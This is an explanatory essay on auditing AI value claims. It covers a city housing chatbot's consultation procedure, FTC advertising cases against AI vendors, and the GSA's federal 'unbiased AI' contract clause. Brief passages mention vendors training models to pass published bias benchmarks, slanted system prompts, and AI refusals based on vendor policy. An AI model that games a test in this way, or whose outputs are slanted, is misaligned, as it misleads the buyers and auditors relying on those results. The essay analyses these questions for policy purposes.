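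A high score shows that a model follows a written constitution better than its competitors do, but not that it reflects a community's values. AI models helped write the constitutions for the main tests, and no community had to approve them. If a housing office wrote "encourage tenants to settle disputes without going to court", a chatbot could follow that rule perfectly and rank first even if tenants facing unlawful evictions hated it.

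Readers can also interpret the same text differently. When Chang and colleagues gave one model the personas of 20 historical figures, from Lenin to Pope Francis, its judgments about kindness varied along a line from secular to religious. Because the scores are relative and averaged over many prompts, they don't show how often a model breaks a particular rule. The city would need to test each rule directly and separately survey residents on whether they accept the rules.

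### The evidence a procedure should leave

An outsider should be able to reconstruct who took part and what came of it. The table lists the records this requires.

| Record | Writer | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations, response rates and drop-outs for each group | An outside recruiter | Who was missing |
| Payments for time, travel and childcare | The city's accounts office | Whether people on low incomes could afford to attend |
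| Votes by group, with dissent in the dissenters' own words | An independent facilitator | Whether the same group kept losing |
| A trace from each proposal to a rule or a written refusal | The city, with checks by the facilitator | Whether the input changed anything |
| A later survey of people who were not consulted | An outside survey firm | Whether other residents accept the rules |
| A renewal date | The city | When the claim lapses |

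The response rate can matter more than the size of the sample. If 60% of the people invited to a city survey answer and 70% of those approve a rule, approval among everyone invited could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, because the views of the other 40% are unknown. Matching respondents to the city's population by age and language narrows that range only if people who answer hold similar views to people of the same age and language who don't.

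*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording dissent by marking each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested rule has a main version and at least one minority version, with equal standing in the document. An underdetermined rule deliberately leaves a question open until the system is in use, for instance because the system will operate under several countries' laws.

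Beltoft and colleagues apply the label "contested" only when a disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. These conditions are meant to keep the label from becoming a way to avoid decisions. They also want the same body to draft both versions, since a minority's position could lose because it was badly written. If one group's position is always the minority version, the record shows it.

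The trace should include the participants' original words. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which drew on 3,000 opinions, found that AI-written summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. An office that kept only such a summary could lose minority objections before its staff began drafting rules.

Rules also become outdated as residents and benefit laws change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in collective alignment, a public feedback mechanism. A city can go further by setting a date when its claim expires unless it consults residents again.

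### Bad outcomes and decorative consultation

A sound procedure can still produce a bad rule. For example, a carefully chosen panel might vote that the chatbot should stop mentioning appeal rights to tenants whom the office suspects of fraud. That rule would be unjust even if every record were in order. Beltoft and colleagues would keep such matters out of the vote by treating commitments based on human rights as settled from the start.

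Großmann finds principles from a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but argues that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Beltoft and colleagues similarly concede that whoever designs the procedure decides who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before any participant has authorised those choices.

This is a good reason not to infer from a clean audit that the chatbot's values are right, or even that they are the community's, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that 90 named or numbered people voted under published rules. The designers' choices are few enough to list, so a resident whom the lottery excluded can object to the specific choice that excluded them.

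The other worry is that consultation can be done only for show. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from staged participation that legitimises a decision already made, through informing and consulting people, to giving them real power. They don't insist on one rung, but they want designers to declare which one they have chosen. OpenAI's survey was consultation, since OpenAI's own reviewers made the final decisions.

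The housing office can make it easier to detect a panel held only for show by publishing its draft rules before the panel meets. If the final rules are identical, an auditor can check the votes to see whether residents agreed with the draft, and the written refusals to see whether the office overruled them. The auditor can also send the same requests to the chatbot before and after the rules take effect. If the answers don't change, the new rules may only describe what the vendor's product already did.

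An organised group might also try to capture the process. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided three-quarters of the deciding body acted in good faith. The simulation is weak evidence about a real landlords' association, but the three-quarters condition is some reason to fill the panel by lottery instead of asking for volunteers.

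### The community-values promise, rewritten

The office could replace its claim about the whole community with one about the people who use the chatbot most:

- Policy and version: policy V-1, version 1. It contains five rules on matters the law leaves open, such as whether the assistant mentions other benefits without being asked. A paid panel of 90 housing-benefit claimants, 30 for each of the three languages, proposes and votes on the rules. A rule passes only if at least 20 of the 30 in every language approve. The office publishes failed proposals with the arguments on both sides, and may refuse a passed rule only in writing, with reasons.
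- Actions and period: the panel's work in January and February 2026, and replies from the public chatbot, under one fixed configuration, from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The claim lapses on 31 March 2028.
- Obtainable records with named writers: the six records in the table above, the auditor's copies of 1,000 replies (200 for each rule), labels from two outside housing advisers, and the city's record of the configuration.
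- Decision rule: the city claims that it followed the procedure, that fewer than 10% of replies break each rule, and that most of the claimants who answer a later survey find each rule acceptable. For each rule, up to 12 bad replies support the claim and 28 or more contradict it. The survey firm invites claimants at random, excluding the panel, until 300 have answered in each language. For each rule and language, 165 or more acceptances support the claim and 135 or fewer contradict it. A missing vote count or an unexplained refusal contradicts the claim about procedure. The whole claim is supported only if every part is, and one contradicted part contradicts it. Any other result, or a response rate below 50% in any language, makes it undecidable.

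The survey asks whether a rule is acceptable, because people can accept a rule they wouldn't have written. A rule that 60% of a language group accepts has about a 97% chance of passing in that group. Across five rules and three languages, however, the chance that all 15 results pass is only roughly 60%, so the office may need a larger survey if support is that low.

If the results support the claim, the web page could read: "Ninety people who claim housing benefit wrote five of the assistant's rules. In a later survey of claimants, most respondents in each language found every rule acceptable." The page should link to the failed proposals and the refusals. It shouldn't call the rules the community's values, because landlords, other taxpayers and people who never applied for benefit had no vote.

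Paying 90 people $25 an hour for 28 hours would cost $63,000, not including interpreters, childcare or the survey. An office without that money could publish the rules its own staff wrote and name the manager who approved them, without claiming that the rules reflect community values.

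## Vague and specific claims in law: advertising rules and US federal contracts

If the housing office breaks one of the rewritten promises, the failure will be clear, whereas the original wording would have let the office dispute it. Companies also choose between vague and specific claims when they advertise, and US law gives them a reason to stay vague. An advertiser needs evidence for a specific factual claim before making it, but the law usually allows puffery, which is general praise that customers wouldn't take as a statement of fact.

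### Why vague praise is safer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, set out both halves of this rule in policy statements in the 1980s. A company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim (substantiation). How much evidence it needs depends on factors including the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to a level of proof, as in "tests show", the company needs at least that much. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously.

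In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI writing. Workado also told customers that its developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

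The FTC could test the 98% figure because it was a number. The claim "the AI detector you can trust" would have been much harder to test. A more careful advertiser would also have said what kind of text the figure applied to, since a detector could do well on student essays and badly on web pages.

Regulators can treat an advertising claim as factual even if it contains no numbers. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC took this to mean that the service could do a human lawyer's job. The company hadn't tested whether it could. An FTC order finalised in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

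Claims about values get more protection. The conservative media organisation PragerU sued YouTube and its owner, Google, for false advertising, arguing that YouTube presented itself as open to all views but restricted PragerU's videos. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against PragerU, treating statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" as opinion or puffery. A court might well treat the claim that an assistant "reflects our community's values" the same way. It is harder to predict how a court would treat "politically neutral", which sounds more like a factual claim but has no agreed test.

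The FTC's rules cover commerce, so they probably don't reach a city's web page about a free public service, but they do apply to the company that sells the city its chatbot. That company can make a specific claim without penalty if it has good evidence, but the evidence costs money. A vendor that paid for it could advertise only a narrow result, while a competitor could advertise "responsible AI" without that expense. A large buyer can change this by refusing vague answers. The US government, one of the largest buyers, began to require neutrality in 2025.

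### A neutrality requirement without a measure

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The White House budget office explained how to apply them in December, in memo M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gives the principles as follows:

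- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

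The second principle is partly about intent. Training data could make a model lean heavily to one side without anyone intending it. To find out what the developer intended, an auditor would need the developer's training records and its instructions to the model.

The exception for visible judgments also makes the principle less strict than the word "neutrality" suggests. The executive order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A developer could therefore argue that a slanted model complies because anyone can read the instruction that slants it. Fisher and colleagues would call this transparency, which they list separately from giving everyone the same balanced answer.

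Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a system card, or a similar card for the model or its data
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

A leading AI company probably has the first three already, because its other customers want them. A "general inbox" satisfies the fourth, and the memo doesn't require the vendor to count the messages or publish them.

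An agency can buy a model without requesting the evidence that bears most directly on neutrality, although the memo requires it to obtain enough information to judge compliance. If the agency decides it needs more, it can request the system prompt, the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and benchmark scores for bias, honesty or accuracy. It can also ask which outputs the filters block, whether the vendor changed the model to comply with foreign rules, and what a reseller has added to someone else's model.

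The memo's "minimum threshold" and its "enhanced" one both concern the amount of documentation. The memo contains no measure of bias and no score that a model must reach. It suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but doesn't specify the topics, the number of pairs or an acceptable result. Two agencies could therefore read the same documents about the same model and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the memo's rules.

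The consequences for a vendor are more definite. Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about something material to payment can also owe three times the government's losses. A vendor that reports "97% of our paired prompts got equally helpful answers" takes a risk if it knows the figure is wrong, but it would be hard to prove that "we are committed to neutrality" was a lie. The requirement therefore gives vendors the same incentive to be vague that advertising law does, unless the contract itself asks for a figure.

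### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to turn the principles into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. The draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. It gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma and dropped the exception for judgments that users can see. Under that wording, a vendor could no longer have defended a slanted system prompt by publishing it.

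The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the GSA removed this ban in June but made the neutrality requirement stricter. The new draft required vendors to "ensure" compliance, without mentioning efforts to comply. It no longer named a particular ideology, and it listed the ways a vendor might introduce one, including the choice of training data and the system prompt.

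The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Under the new duty quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis.

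| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" compliance with both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | No such ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
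| Notice of a change that increases bias | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days, or as soon as practicable after an unplanned change | Within seven days of identifying it |
| Government's own tests | Yes, with no duty to disclose them | Yes, with disclosure only if it cites bias as grounds for adverse action | Yes |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
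| Vendor's costs if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The seven-day notice and the government's right to test therefore survived all three versions, but the terms "commercial efforts" and "ensure" did not. Neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports whether the government must still disclose a benchmark before acting on its results.

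The phrase "Unbiased AI Principles" is also mostly gone from the clause. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that vendors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request. The clause no longer lists the principles, so vendors have to look them up in the executive order, which includes the ban on ideological dogmas that the GSA deleted from the clause.

### What the final clause still lacks

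Measured against the four elements of an auditable claim, the final clause is partly complete on three and has almost nothing on the fourth.

The policy is written and dated, but its main terms are open to argument. "Objectivity" could mean any of the properties that researchers measure as neutrality. "Reasonable efforts" also makes compliance depend on the vendor's conduct rather than the model's answers. A vendor with careful procedures and a slanted model might comply, while one that did no testing could breach the clause even if its model was balanced.

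One duty in the sentence has no such qualifier. The vendor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, this applies to the vendor rather than the model, which can't be what the GSA meant. If it applies to the model's answers, it is the easiest part of the sentence to check, because an agency could send the model 200 questions that each lack an essential fact and count how many replies mention that it is missing.

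The clause is fairly clear about which actions it covers and for how long. The duty applies to factual and analytical requests to the model the government bought, for as long as the contract lasts. The clause doesn't specify whether the agency should judge single answers or a pattern across many.

The clause is strongest on records. The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users receive it, with their settings and filters, instead of relying on the vendor's scores for a bare model. Zava notes that the vendor only has to make "best efforts" to provide the tools for this. For AI agents, the vendor must also supply an audit trail of intermediate steps, the sources the system retrieved and which people had access as reviewers. The trail covers only what the system already records, and according to the clause, this summary isn't a faithful explanation of the model's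 internal reasoning.

The seven-day notice is a weaker record, because the vendor writes it and the seven days start only when the vendor identifies a change it has to report. Suppose a vendor changes a model on 1 May and discovers on 20 June that its answers have become more biased. Notice is due by 27 June, so the agency could use the changed model for eight weeks before the vendor missed its deadline. A vendor that never tests for bias may never identify such a change. The notice is still useful when it arrives, because it must describe the change, its purpose, the evaluation and any negative effects found.

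An auditor could establish what a model did and still be unable to tell whether the vendor had kept to the contract, because the contract gives no rule for deciding this. The clause requires notice of a "material change that materially increases" output bias, but it sets no number for "material" or "materially". If the share of unequal answers rose from 4% to 6%, one vendor could report a 50% increase and another could dismiss it as two percentage points. The government's tests also have no stated pass mark, and the government can suspend a model at any time, whatever the results.

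### The arguments over the clause

The executive order's main reason for the requirement is that officials and the public need reliable answers from AI, and ideology can make answers less reliable. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order also says that the government should be reluctant to regulate private AI products, but that this doesn't oblige it to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. This is a fair argument for a buyer setting conditions, but an accuracy requirement can't settle most political disputes, because they are about values.

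The lack of a metric was partly deliberate. The order required the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to leave vendors room for different approaches. According to the memo, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A single national test of political bias would suit that tool poorly. But each agency knows what it is buying and could put a suitable measure and pass mark in its own contract, which the memo allows but does not require.

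Vendors objected to the cost and the uncertainty. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, warned in its comments on the March draft that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies with less innovation. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, and that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about the June draft. A duty to "ensure" neutrality would have been especially hard on resellers, which can't retrain the models they sell.

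The GSA responded by softening the duty and capping the costs, and called the result clearer and more commercially workable. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". The softer wording made the duty easier for vendors to meet but did little to settle what counts as bias.

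Critics outside the industry worry about who will interpret the remaining terms. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

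The system is also open to the opposite criticism, because under the memo vendors largely assess themselves. They choose the bias tests, run them and write up the results. Andrew Hall's objection to AI companies grading their own models applies more strongly here, since a good grade can now help win a contract. The GSA clause addresses this by letting the government do its own testing, but the government has political interests, so it isn't a neutral examiner either. A published decision rule would prevent vendors from choosing flattering tests and officials from failing a model for reasons not in the contract.

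### Secret and published benchmarks

A vendor can train a model for a published test, as researchers have done with Anthropic's test of even-handedness. If an agency keeps its questions secret, a vendor has to improve the model's behaviour more generally to be confident of passing.

The government's test questions are hard to keep secret when the vendor runs the system under test, because they may pass through the vendor's own computers and logs on their way to the model. The March draft addressed this through contract terms that classed the benchmarks as government data, which vendors may not use to train or improve their models, and restricted staff from reading such data. A vendor that broke these rules could prepare for the next round, and the agency might never find out, so the agency should replace some of its questions each round.

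The bigger drawback is that a vendor can't contest a hidden test. The agency's answer key might treat a disputed question as settled, or its automated grader might share the tendency to label neutral text as left-leaning that Sakhawat and colleagues found. To show either fault, the vendor would need the questions, the replies and the scores. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade group asked the GSA to disclose its benchmarks at the time of contracting and to give vendors a chance to fix problems. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already included written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause.

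June's compromise on disclosure was to reveal a benchmark only when the government relied on it against a vendor. This protects most of the questions and gives an accused vendor something to examine, but it leaves room for selective use of results. Suppose an agency runs 20 independent bias tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a perfectly acceptable model. The chance that the model fails at least one is:

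1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

An agency that wanted to drop the vendor could then disclose the one failed test and withhold the 19 passes. The vendor would see a real failure but wouldn't know that it was weak evidence.

Full publication would solve that problem but let vendors train their models for the test. It would be better to publish the rules and withhold the test questions. Before testing begins, the agency would publish its definition of bias, the list of topics, a few sample questions, the number of tests, the grading instructions and the pass mark. It would also publish a hash of each question set, so that it couldn't change the questions without detection after seeing the results. If the model failed, the agency would give the vendor the questions and scores from every test in that round, then retire those questions.

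This would require the agency to write a new set of questions after each dispute, and vendors could still train on the published topics. Such training would not be much of a problem, because a model that learns to handle a listed topic fairly, however the user words the question, meets the government's requirement. The list would remain political, but vendors and the public could argue about it before anyone lost a contract.

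### Terms a city could borrow

The federal clause doesn't bind the housing office, but parts of it would suit the office's contract with its developer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's evaluation window. Before replacing a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days if the new one is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one.

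If another company controls the old model's retirement, the vendor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. A city that buys through a reseller should ask to see the original company's retirement notices, because the reseller doesn't control the retirement date and can't extend it.

The office could use the window to test the new model against a threshold set in advance. Suppose the contract defines a material decline as a rise of more than 3 percentage points in the failure rate. The office sends 1,000 stored requests to the chatbot with the old model and again with the new one. Staff find that 25 requests fail only with the new model and 10 fail only with the old one. The failure rate has risen by 1.5 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The office could accept the new model and publish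 in its log that the replacement is probably slightly worse.

For changes that keep the same model name, the office should ask for notice before the change instead of seven days after the developer identifies harm. It should also repeat the 1,000 requests every month, since the developer might not look for problems that matter to tenants. To give the test any force, the contract would also need to require the developer to restore the old version or let the city end the contract without a penalty if the decline exceeds 3 points.
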